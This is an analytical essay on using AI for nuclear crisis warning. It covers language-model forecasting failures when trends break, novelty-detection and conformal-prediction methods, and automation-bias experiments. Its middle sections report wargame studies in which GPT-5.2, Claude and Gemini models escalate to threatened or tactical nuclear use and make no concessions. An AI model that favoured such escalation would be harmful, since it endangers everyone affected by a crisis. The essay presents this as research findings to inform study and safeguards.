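The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, partly because they seemed poor at producing original insights. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdrew this, citing open mathematical problems that models had since solved. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the results support his revised view.

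### How the record holds up when something new happens

None of these results is broken down by how unprecedented the event was. ForecastBench separates market questions from data-series questions, and Metaculus separates questions by format, but both count a question about an unprecedented event the same as one about next month's petrol price. A system could therefore match superforecasters overall while doing badly on the rare questions that resemble a new kind of crisis, or while doing better on them than people do.

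In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that the main open question is how forecasting skill declines on unfamiliar types of question. One such type is the conditional question, which a leader in a crisis might ask to learn whether putting bombers on alert would make an attack more likely. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did markedly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Forecasters have also had trouble predicting progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. One such surprise proves little, but Alexander describes forecasters underestimating AI year after year, which suggests a shared habit of expecting the old pace to continue.

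In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) come closest to a direct test of broken patterns. They gave about thirty language models the early part of a series of numbers and asked for a range of possible later values. Some series came from an empire-building computer game, some from simulated epidemics and some from real records. They checked whether more capable models, as ranked by general benchmarks, forecast better. In the table, 1 would mean that accuracy rose perfectly in step with capability, and −1 that it fell perfectly in step as capability rose.

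| Series, at long range | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strategy game | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics that grow exponentially, then collapse | −0.62 |
| Steady growth with the same kind of collapse | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005 | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | −0.41 |
| Modern US influenza | +0.14, not significant |

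When accelerating growth broke from its trend, the more capable models forecast less accurately than the weaker ones. They detected the acceleration and extended it further, so the upper end of their forecast range was far above the actual values. The COVID, housing and inflation series were chosen because they contained such a break, but the measles data were not, and they showed the same effect.

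Telling the models the country and start date turned the COVID result positive but made no difference for hyperinflation, although they could identify the inflationary crisis in 46 of 48 checks. On Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the relevant precedent in its working, writing that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but then went back to "following the trend". Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

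Whether this carries over to warning depends on the form of the question. Merrill and colleagues scored whole ranges with the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or less, y is the value that occurs, and the second term is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The integral sums the Brier scores over every possible threshold. Suppose 30 vehicles leave a garrison. Two forecasts each gave an 80 per cent chance of 30, but one gave the remaining 20 per cent to 60 and the other gave it to 600. Both forecasts gave a 20 per cent chance of more than 50 vehicles, so both have a Brier score of 0.04 at that threshold, but their CRPS values are 1.2 and 22.8 respectively.

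On yes-or-no questions about the strategy game, the more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. The problem may therefore never affect an agency that only asks whether an attack will come this week, but it might affect one that asks how far a mobilisation will go. In the steady-growth series, a broken pattern wasn't enough to cause the problem. Most forecasting contests would not reveal it, because they score yes-or-no answers.

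### Language models playing out nuclear crises

Researchers have also tested how language models act in invented crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of imaginary countries. The models could negotiate trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most had rare runs that ended in extreme violence or nuclear use. Peaceful actions were still more common.

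In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers through 21 games, 329 turns in all. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance and a fear of being struck first. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the other side's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

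Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice. The table shows Payne's percentages as the number of times each model went at least that far.

| Model | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2, both through simulated accidents |

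In 20 of the 21 games, both sides at least signalled with nuclear weapons. No model made even a minimal concession, and only a quarter of nuclear-level moves led the opponent to back down. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a time limit, but the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

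The models' forecasts are more relevant to warning than the body count. On an escalation ladder that went up to 1,000 points, Claude's predictions of the opponent's next move were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The predictions were least accurate when an opponent departed from its past behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly signalled stronger action than it took. On turn 19, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted a conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. Israel made a similar inference from Egypt's twenty call-ups.

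In a second game, Gemini's written reasoning included the possibility that "crying wolf" was cover for a real strike, but Gemini forecast only a nuclear threat. Payne counts this as a danger seen and then ignored. That may be a little harsh, because GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war.

Jensen and colleagues' benchmark produced very different results on how readily models choose nuclear weapons. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, varied the country and wording, and put every version to eight models five times, for some 380,000 answers. Models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of escalation answers and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent. GPT-5.2 was in both studies. Much of the difference comes from the format, since a game gives a model many turns in which to threaten or use nuclear weapons and an opponent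 who applies pressure. Neither study's figures therefore describe a fixed trait of the model.

When only the name of the country being advised changed, the share of nuclear answers rose from 10 per cent for the United States to 31 per cent for North Korea. Some of this difference may be justified, because countries do have different doctrines. It could also reflect a reputation learned from decades of writing about North Korea, and the benchmark cannot separate the two explanations.

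The answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model selected a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The toy classifier, by contrast, returns the same number for the same inputs. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that leaves some randomness in the output, so some of this variation was expected. An agency could ask many times and average the answers, but someone with time to ask only once could not tell whether another run would give a different answer.

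All these studies measure which action a model picks when it acts as a country's leader or adviser in a situation the researchers have described to it. None of the studies required a model to decide, from evidence such as launchers in a forest, whether there was a crisis at all. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to grade against and no human answers for comparison. How recklessly or cautiously a model plays may not indicate how well it can judge whether a rival is bluffing.

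### Do generated scenarios narrow or widen what planners imagine?

Planners can also ask a language model for possibilities instead of a verdict. Some scholars of nuclear decision-making expect this to make planners less imaginative. Forecasting estimates what is likely, while foresight explores what might happen so that people are less surprised by it. A fluent, detailed scenario can make a possibility look like a forecast. If a model keeps producing scenarios with a Chinese nuclear response to American naval movements near Taiwan, planners may come to expect that response, however implausible it was at the start. Agreement between several models would make planners more confident, even if the models agree only because they were trained on much the same text. A rival that sees the resulting preparations may also react in ways that seem to confirm the scenario.

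Leo Keay takes the opposite view in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, the London defence institute. Human planners work through only a handful of scenarios, and nuclear theory rests on a small number of crises and war games. Keay gives a language model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, has it weigh escalation against restraint, and repeats this hundreds of times under varying conditions to map possible paths rather than make a prediction. In simulated wars between the United States and China, a side tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the regional war, well before its survival was in question. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the wars most often ended in stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

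Keay reports that tabletop exercises with people led to similar conclusions. This support is weaker than it appears, because the model had been given insights from such exercises. Hundreds of runs also don't guarantee hundreds of different ideas, since they all come from one model trained on one body of text. An attack that nobody has written about may not appear however many times the model is run.

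Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, and models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. In those answers, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and seldom proposed anything new. But the questions asked for a recommendation, and asking for the strangest plausible attack might have produced more new ideas.

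Neither side has run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to give a model to some planners but not others and compare the range of attacks each group thinks of. The answer probably depends on when planners consult the model. If they first list the ways a rival could strike without moving its launchers, and then ask the model what is missing, it can only lengthen their list. Planners who start from the model's list may never think of an attack it omits, such as one from submarines.

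## Technical safeguards: recognising novelty, abstaining and simulating

Planners can't list every new kind of crisis in advance, even with a language model's help, but developers can try to make a classifier recognise an unfamiliar case when one arrives. Out-of-distribution detection adds a second calculation that compares the new case with the training data and gives it a novelty score. If the score passes a threshold, the classifier abstains, returning "unknown" instead of a label. Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from photographs, hospital records and business data.

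### Distance, density and disagreement

One novelty score is the distance from the new case to the past ones. Many developers use the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each indicator normally varies:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new case's list of indicators, μ is their average in one category of past cases, and Σ records how much the indicators vary and how they move together. Thirty extra launchers outside their garrison add little to D if the number swings by fifty every month, but a lot if it hardly ever changes. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest category. For a neural network, developers usually calculate this distance from the values the network computes just before its answer.

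Those values may leave out whatever makes the case new. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, because nothing in training had required the network to tell a dog from a cat. Similarly, training a classifier to separate exercises from attack preparations does not require it to learn what distinguishes an epidemic from either.

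Extra inputs would help, up to a point. A solar-storm input would increase the distance when a storm arrived, though it would not help the toy classifier itself. But every other rare event with its own input would increase the distance too. With inputs for 100 such events, each with a one in 1,000 chance of occurring on a given day, about one day in ten would count as novel. When Li and colleagues restricted the distance to the most informative features, the AUC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But features chosen for one kind of novelty made other kinds harder to detect, and nobody can choose features for a crisis that has not happened.

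Density models estimate how common cases like the new one were in the past, and flag rare ones as novel. Li and colleagues show why a more accurate model can be worse at detecting novelty. Suppose an indicator averages 0 in familiar cases and 2 in novel ones, with the same spread. An accurate model of the familiar cases is centred on 0, so it flags unusually low values as readily as high ones. A wildly inaccurate model centred far below 0 detects novelty better, because its density falls steadily as the indicator rises. A good detector would compare how common a case is among novel crises with how common it is among familiar ones, but past data can only be used to estimate how common it is among familiar ones.

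The third method trains several models on the same data from different random starting points and measures how much their answers differ. The group is called a deep ensemble. A common measure uses entropy, which is 0 when a probability is 0 or 1 and highest when it is 0.5:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

If five models each give a 50 per cent chance of attack, their disagreement score is zero, because they all rate the case as equally ambiguous. If three give 99 per cent and two give 5 per cent, the score is 0.55, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two categories. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando prove in *Position* (2026) that the number of models also caps the score, so a strange case and a far stranger one can score nearly the same. They write that the method measures "disagreement among existing hypotheses, not ignorance about missing ones".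 *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of models that stand in for engineering simulations, adds that the calculation does not explicitly compare new inputs with the training inputs. Models that have learned nearly the same thing can therefore agree on a wrong answer.

Ensembles beat single models at recognising unfamiliar cases. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained five models on 44 measurements from intensive-care patients and used newborns as the unfamiliar group. Disagreement among the models gave an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the ensemble's ordinary confidence. In a test on photographs published with *probly* (2026), a software package for measuring uncertainty, deep ensembles clearly outperformed a single model. An AUC of 0.75 still leaves a one in four chance that a random familiar patient looks stranger than a random newborn. Li and colleagues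 also found in one experiment that this kind of signal faded as familiar data accumulated, because the plausible models converged. Ten more years of quiet days could therefore make the models in a crisis classifier's ensemble agree more on every case, including cases unlike any of those days.

### When novelty can be learned

Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm could do this job in general. The extended version by Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, calls detection learnable if, for every possible pairing of familiar and novel cases under consideration:

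E[R(A(S)) − min R(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) approaches 0 as n grows

S is a set of n familiar cases, A(S) is the rule the algorithm learns from them, and R is a rule's expected error on a mixture of familiar and novel cases. min R(h) is the lowest error any permitted rule can achieve. The algorithm never trains on a novel case, but the error of the rule it learns must still approach this minimum.

No algorithm can always meet this standard if familiar and novel cases can have the same inputs. Fang and colleagues prove that even when the two groups never overlap, standard fully connected neural networks can learn to detect novel cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Three yes-or-no indicators have eight combinations, so a developer could list the ones that have occurred. Thirty indicators have about a billion, and a record of 600 cases would leave nearly all of them unlisted,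 including most of the harmless ones.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) is more optimistic, proving that detection is learnable if every novel case lies more than some known distance from every familiar one. The procedure in effect accepts a case as familiar only if it falls within that distance of a past case. This may be why detectors do well on tests where the novel images look nothing like the familiar ones. But an adversary who hides an attack inside an annual exercise deliberately removes the gap that the proof requires.

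Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and later experiments support this conclusion. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors across seventeen collections of images. The Mahalanobis distance had the best average result but failed badly on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The method whose worst result was least bad still did poorly on two other collections. A detector's record on missile photographs would therefore be a poor guide to how it handles troop movements.

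Tests of novelty detection can also mislabel familiar cases as new. One image that a standard benchmark counted as very unfamiliar was a re-encoded copy of a familiar one. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test whose supposedly new category was already in the training data, so the detector was penalised for correctly calling it familiar. The error was large enough to reverse the result, though a check of 24 standard tests suggested that the usual way of building them does not introduce it. A test built from past crises could easily repeat the mistake if one crisis is held out while closely related ones stay in the training set.

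Li and colleagues also tried adding an "unseen" category. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice. A crisis classifier with the false alarms from 1983 and 1995 in its "unseen" category might recognise another research rocket but still mislabel the solar storm.

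### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Conformal prediction leaves the classifier unchanged and turns its scores into a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency. The developers set aside n past cases that the classifier did not train on. For each, they calculate how badly the true label fits, for instance as one minus the probability the classifier gave it. They sort these scores and choose as a cut-off, q, the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate they accept. The output for a new case x is:

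C(x) = all labels y whose score s(x, y) is at most q

With 99 past cases and an α of 5 per cent, q is the 95th smallest score, say 0.6. If a rival disperses its launchers and silences its radios while its leaders stay in their offices, the toy classifier gives each label 50 per cent. Both labels score 0.5, which is below q, so the set contains both, and an analyst can read that as an abstention. If the leaders also move to shelter, attack preparation scores 0.12 and no attack scores 0.88, so the set contains only attack preparation.

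The method guarantees that the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α, even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier produces larger sets. But the guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 past cases and the new one is equally likely. The new case's score then has an equal chance of taking any of the 100 ranks, and so a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. An unprecedented crisis breaks this assumption because it comes after something has changed, such as a weapon or a doctrine, so the 95 per cent chance is no longer guaranteed.

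Label shift alone can break the guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) changed only the mix of diagnoses in a test set, and coverage fell below the promised level. A crisis that makes attacks a thousand times more likely would change the mix of outcomes far more.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it can hide failures on the rare ones. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, applied the method to one of the models behind VIEWS, aiming for ranges that would contain the actual number of deaths 90 per cent of the time. The ranges did so in 98 per cent of the months without deaths but only 52 per cent of the months with them. Because about 87 per cent of months had no deaths, the overall figure was 92 per cent, above the target.

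Their remedy sets a separate cut-off for each range of outcomes, which brought coverage to about 90 per cent for both groups but made the predicted ranges wider. Applied to a crisis classifier, it would need past attacks from which to calculate a cut-off for "attack". With fewer than nine, it could never exclude that label at 90 per cent confidence, so with none, as for nuclear attack, every day's set of possible labels would include "attack". That is a fair summary of the evidence, but it would not help a duty officer.

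COVID-19 showed that an unprecedented event can weaken these guarantees. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, set the cut-offs with data from the next six months, and tested them on what followed. The target was 90 per cent coverage. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77 on another. The models that depended most on a single input tended to lose the most coverage, and developers can measure that dependence before deploying a model. The measurement helped predict losses for one family of decision-tree models but was a weak predictor for neural networks, and one task with a dominant input lost little coverage.

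Researchers are developing corrections for cases that are not exchangeable. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) estimates the loss of coverage from unlabelled observations of the new conditions. A hospital that buys a new scanner can easily collect these observations, but in a crisis very few are available before someone has to act.

### Many samples, one crisis

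Other methods look for a change in the whole stream of data. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, pair each new observation with a random old one and have a neural network guess which is newer. If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time. After n guesses, S of them correct, the program calculates:

M = e^S / ((1 + e) / 2)ⁿ

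The monitor issues an alert when M reaches 100. If nothing has changed, the chance that M ever gets that high is at most 1 per cent. A correct guess multiplies M by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, so even an unbroken run of correct guesses takes 13 observations to trigger an alert. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing by camera. It needed 15 observations on average to detect a degraded camera and 22 to detect a new airport, compared with 38 and 63 for an older method.

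Luo and colleagues say it is arguably impossible to tell from a single observation whether the distribution has changed or a rare event has occurred. They designed their method for gradual change over repeated tasks and say it should not trigger emergency action after one sudden event. RAND's tests for data decay need labels as well as observations.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared the two approaches on aerial photographs. Tests on groups of 16, 32 or 64 images generally performed better with larger groups, though some were reliable even at 16. Methods that scored one image at a time produced results within milliseconds, but their AUC was only 0.71 to 0.77.

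An agency could get its 13 observations by recording the launchers every hour, but the readings would mostly repeat each other, because launchers that are in the forest at noon will probably still be there at one o'clock. The alert would also show only that this week differs from last month, which the analysts already know. In Lee's study, standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, including the one that lost almost no coverage, and the size of the measured shift did not indicate which models would fail.

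### What abstention catches in the toy model

Suppose the toy classifier abstains whenever a case lies more than one unit from every past case. The table compares this rule with the other methods for three situations absent from the 600 past cases.

| | Storm during an epidemic | Submarine attack | All inputs three times the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Distance to nearest past case | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
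| Past cases with these inputs | 50 | Many | None |
| Five retrained models | All near 88% | All near 0.25% | All near 100% |
| Conformal set | Attack preparation | No attack | Attack preparation |
| Result with the distance rule | False alarm | Miss | Abstains |

Distance and density measures detect the third situation. Disagreement between models probably doesn't, because five logistic regressions trained on the same cases would all extend much the same slope. Conformal prediction doesn't detect it either, because it inherits the classifier's unjustified confidence. Neural networks might extrapolate in different directions and so disagree, but a developer would have to test whether they do.

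No method in the table flags the storm or the submarine attack. As with the alert threshold, a rule strict enough to flag them would also flag every past case with the same inputs. Abstention therefore protects against crises with unusual inputs, but a crisis with familiar inputs and a new cause may be more dangerous.

### "Unknown" with minutes left

In strategic warning, an "unknown" result can be useful because analysts may have days to redirect a satellite, check for an epidemic or telephone the rival government. The result is more useful if the display also lists the nearest past cases and the indicator furthest outside its usual range. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Air Force (Warren, Menthe et al., 2025), advises analysts to learn the limits of a system's training data so that they can anticipate its errors.

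Tactical warning leaves no time for such inquiry, since a submarine-launched missile may give leaders just over three minutes. If the classifier abstains, people must make the judgement themselves with less time left. Someone must also decide beforehand what an "unknown" result triggers. If it triggers no alert, the system will miss an unfamiliar attack, but if it does trigger one, an unfamiliar harmless event will cause a false alarm.

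The most defensible option is probably to carry on as if the classifier did not exist, using satellites, radars and human judgement. That works only if staff can still do the job unaided, and Warren and colleagues want the Air Force to plan for the loss of such skills as AI takes over more analysis. Officers would also need to see the indicators as well as the classifier's output, because in the third situation above, "unknown" alone would hide the fact that all three warning signs were at three times their record.

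A commander also cannot easily convert "unknown" into a probability. Under Bayes' rule, the commander should multiply the prior odds of attack by the ratio of the classifier's abstention rate before attacks to its rate on harmless days, but the rate before attacks is a guess. The average abstention rate is misleading because crisis days are rare. If a classifier abstains on 1 per cent of quiet days and half of all crisis days, its average is still about 1 per cent, so a buyer who expects an answer 99 times in 100 would get one only half the time in a crisis.

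### ROMANCER and simulated crises

Simulation can generate crises that have never happened. *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)* (Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues, RAND, December 2025) presents a prototype intended to overcome drawbacks of older methods such as wargames, which are expensive and hard to repeat, and game theory, which is hard to apply to more than two rivals.

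A user gives ROMANCER a situation and assumptions about how those involved make decisions. The program represents each decision-making body as an agent, software that acts by its own rules, and simulates how the agents interact. It concentrates more on how decision-makers think, feel and relate to one another than on the details of military operations. An agent may misperceive what another is doing, or respond irrationally. Analysts can compare runs to look for strategies that carry a higher risk of escalation than intuition suggests.

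RAND states that ROMANCER is designed only to flag risky strategies. It is not meant to identify good ones, or to predict how particular leaders will respond or how particular scenarios will end. An analyst therefore cannot use it to find out why a rival's launchers are in the forest.

Its inspiration was the RAND Strategy Assessment System, a Cold War simulation with a Red agent for the Soviet side and a Blue agent for the American side. In *Treatment of Escalation in the RAND Strategy Assessment Center*, Glaser and Davis (1983) considered programming the agents' decisions to escalate with either formal decision analysis, which compares options by their possible outcomes, or rules of thumb. They expected the finished agents to run mostly on rules, which people would write and check with the help of formal analysis. With either method, the agents' behaviour came from what the modellers believed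 about the Soviet and American governments.

An invented example shows what such a model can and cannot establish. Two rivals take turns responding to each other's precautions, and each has a probability m of mistaking a precaution for attack preparation. Four mistakes in a row lead to nuclear use, so the risk is m⁴. If announcing precautions in advance halves m, the risk falls to one-sixteenth of its earlier value.

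| Assumed m | Risk without announcements | Risk with announcements | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16% | 0.01% | 16-fold |
| 50% | 6.25% | 0.39% | 16-fold |

The risk without announcements differs 39-fold between the two rows, and no historical record can show which row is right. But announcements reduce the risk by the same factor in both, so an analyst can recommend them without knowing m. ROMANCER is suited to this kind of comparison. The recommendation still depends on the assumption that announcements reassure people. Egypt announced an exercise in 1973 as cover for an attack, and if the rivals remember that, an announcement could raise m and reverse the advice.

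Exploring many possible crises therefore shifts the data problem to the modeller's assumptions, where it does less harm if those assumptions are written down so that critics can change them and rerun the model. Assumptions are harder to write down and change when a language model generates the crises. The Heritage Foundation (2026) used a single language model, trained on the results of the foundation's own tabletop exercises and guided by its own theory, to generate hundreds of possible conflicts over Taiwan in 2030. The foundation intended the runs to test and substantiate that theory, but runs that start from a theory provide little independent support for it. An article in War on the Rocks objects more broadly that language models playing wargames produce data about language models rather than about the people who would make the decisions.

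Developers might also train a classifier's "unseen" category on simulated crises, which are easy to produce in any number. If the result of the experiment with keyboards and porcupines also applies to crises, the classifier would recognise new crises that resemble the simulated ones but still mislabel those that no modeller had imagined.

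## How people act on a warning, and the rules that limit it

A wrong label causes harm only if somebody acts on it or decides because of it not to act. The label passes through several people before it reaches a head of government, and any of them can question it. Whether they do depends on how much time they have, what other information they have and how much they trust the classifier.

### From the screen to a decision

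Suppose the toy classifier gives an 88 per cent chance of attack preparation during the solar storm. A duty analyst sees the alert first and can still look at the inputs. If the analyst passes it on, a supervisor puts it in a report, senior officers discuss the report, and the president or prime minister hears a summary. This may take days, because no missile is in the air. The leader would probably be deciding whether to raise the alert level by recalling crews, dispersing launchers or readying bombers, rather than whether to fire.

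Warnings tend to lose detail as they pass from analysts to leaders. The analyst may know that 44 of 50 similar past cases were attack preparations, while the report gives only the percentage and the leader hears in the briefing that an attack is "very likely". If an ally's assessment and a second agency's report both drew on the same classifier, the leader will appear to have three independent sources when all three rely on that classifier.

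Tactical warning follows the shorter route through the American conferences described earlier, from duty officers to senior commanders and then the president. A submarine-launched missile may allow about three minutes, so nobody would have time to ask which past cases a label came from.

Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber policy, considers an extreme case in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), in which software processes the satellite and radar data, assesses the threat and gives the leader a high-confidence recommendation, with no other person involved. The leader still makes the decision, but has only the information the software supplied.

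### Two sensors and one model

Missile warning has long relied on both infrared satellites and radars because they work by different physics. American officers call this dual phenomenology. Sunlight on clouds caused a false alarm in the Soviet satellite system in 1983, but it could not have caused one on radar. The false alarm at Thule came from a radar echo off the moon, which an infrared satellite would not have registered as a rocket motor.

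If the errors are independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(both false) = f₁ × f₂

Suppose each of the two kinds of sensor produces a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Multiplying those rates gives a false alarm from both on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. Marsh's estimate of more than 19,000 years between confirmed false alarms relied on the same multiplication.

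Now suppose a single model interprets both feeds, and on one day in 10,000 it makes a mistake that affects its reading of both. A false alarm with apparent confirmation would then occur about once in 27 years, even though the sensors would be as reliable as before.

A model trained on both satellite and radar data is likely to treat a satellite's false alarm as confirmed by radar. It learns that a faint radar echo is more likely to be a missile when a satellite has just detected heat, so it accepts weaker radar evidence. This helps it catch real missiles that neither sensor sees clearly. But if the heat was sunlight, the radar "confirmation" is partly the satellite's mistake counted again. Using a separate model for each sensor would reduce the problem, though models trained on the same labelled launches could still make the same mistakes.

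Lin argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape reproduces everything the sensors would report. But this depends on where the AI got its data. If it were connected directly to the satellites and radars, it might have found the mistake, as the officers did, but it could not have done so from the computer's output alone.

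### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as an analyst would by accepting the solar-storm alarm. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as might happen before the submarine attack.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they played ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either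 extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

The share of people who changed their answer after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent among those with the least, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. When people were compared only on familiarity, such as having read about AI in the news, the figures were 19, 29 and 22 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can judge when to check it.

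These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice rather than error. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, little better than guessing, so following an adviser they believed to be well tested was often sensible. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. An experienced analyst watching a familiar army might resemble the first group, but even that analyst would have less reason for confidence in an unprecedented crisis.

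*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compares them with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers rounds with AI advice in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
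|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for practice score and background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow the AI into an error, and the gap remained after adjustment for how well people did in practice. The last row, which Kahn and colleagues treat as evidence of algorithm aversion (the rejection of good advice from a machine), probably overstates it. With AI advice in four of nine conditions, 236 cadets playing five such rounds would produce about 524 cases. The study counted 516, so the count seems to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

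This is encouraging evidence about military training, but it has limits. Only 45 per cent of the cadets invited took part, none was yet an officer, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. Cadets could also check the aircraft against a guide, and no such guide exists for the intentions of a rival's leaders. The experiment did not test errors of omission, which matter most for a missed attack.

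Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a well-tested adviser is sensible in aircraft recognition, but it could mislead officers using a crisis classifier, because the tests would come almost entirely from peacetime, when the classifier does best. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Years of correct labels on quiet days could therefore leave operators less ready to challenge the first wrong label in a crisis.

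Geist and Lohn feared a similar effect from AI's success at everyday tasks, such as planning routes and answering emails. They expected that once a system could play military wargames better than people, commanders would value its suggestions at least as highly as human advisers'. Some participants in the RAND workshops thought nobody would let a computer influence such decisions, while others could easily imagine it. The two groups seemed to divide by age.

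The West Point results complicate that idea about generations. The cadets were more excited about AI than other people their age, but also more worried about its dangers and less likely to think it more accurate than humans.

### When each side's precautions alarm the other

A false alarm can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each use the toy classifier to watch the other and respond to any score above 0.3. The inputs are again launcher dispersal, radio silence and leaders moving to shelter.

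| Day | Event | Inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A's launchers are on exercise when a solar storm cuts their radio links | 1, 1, 0 | B's classifier: 50% |
| Tuesday | B disperses its own launchers and orders radio silence as a precaution | 1, 1, 0 | A's classifier: 50% |
| Wednesday | A keeps its launchers in the forest, orders radio silence and moves its leaders to shelter | 1, 1, 1 | B's classifier: 88% |
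| Thursday | B moves its leaders to shelter | 1, 1, 1 | A's classifier: 88% |

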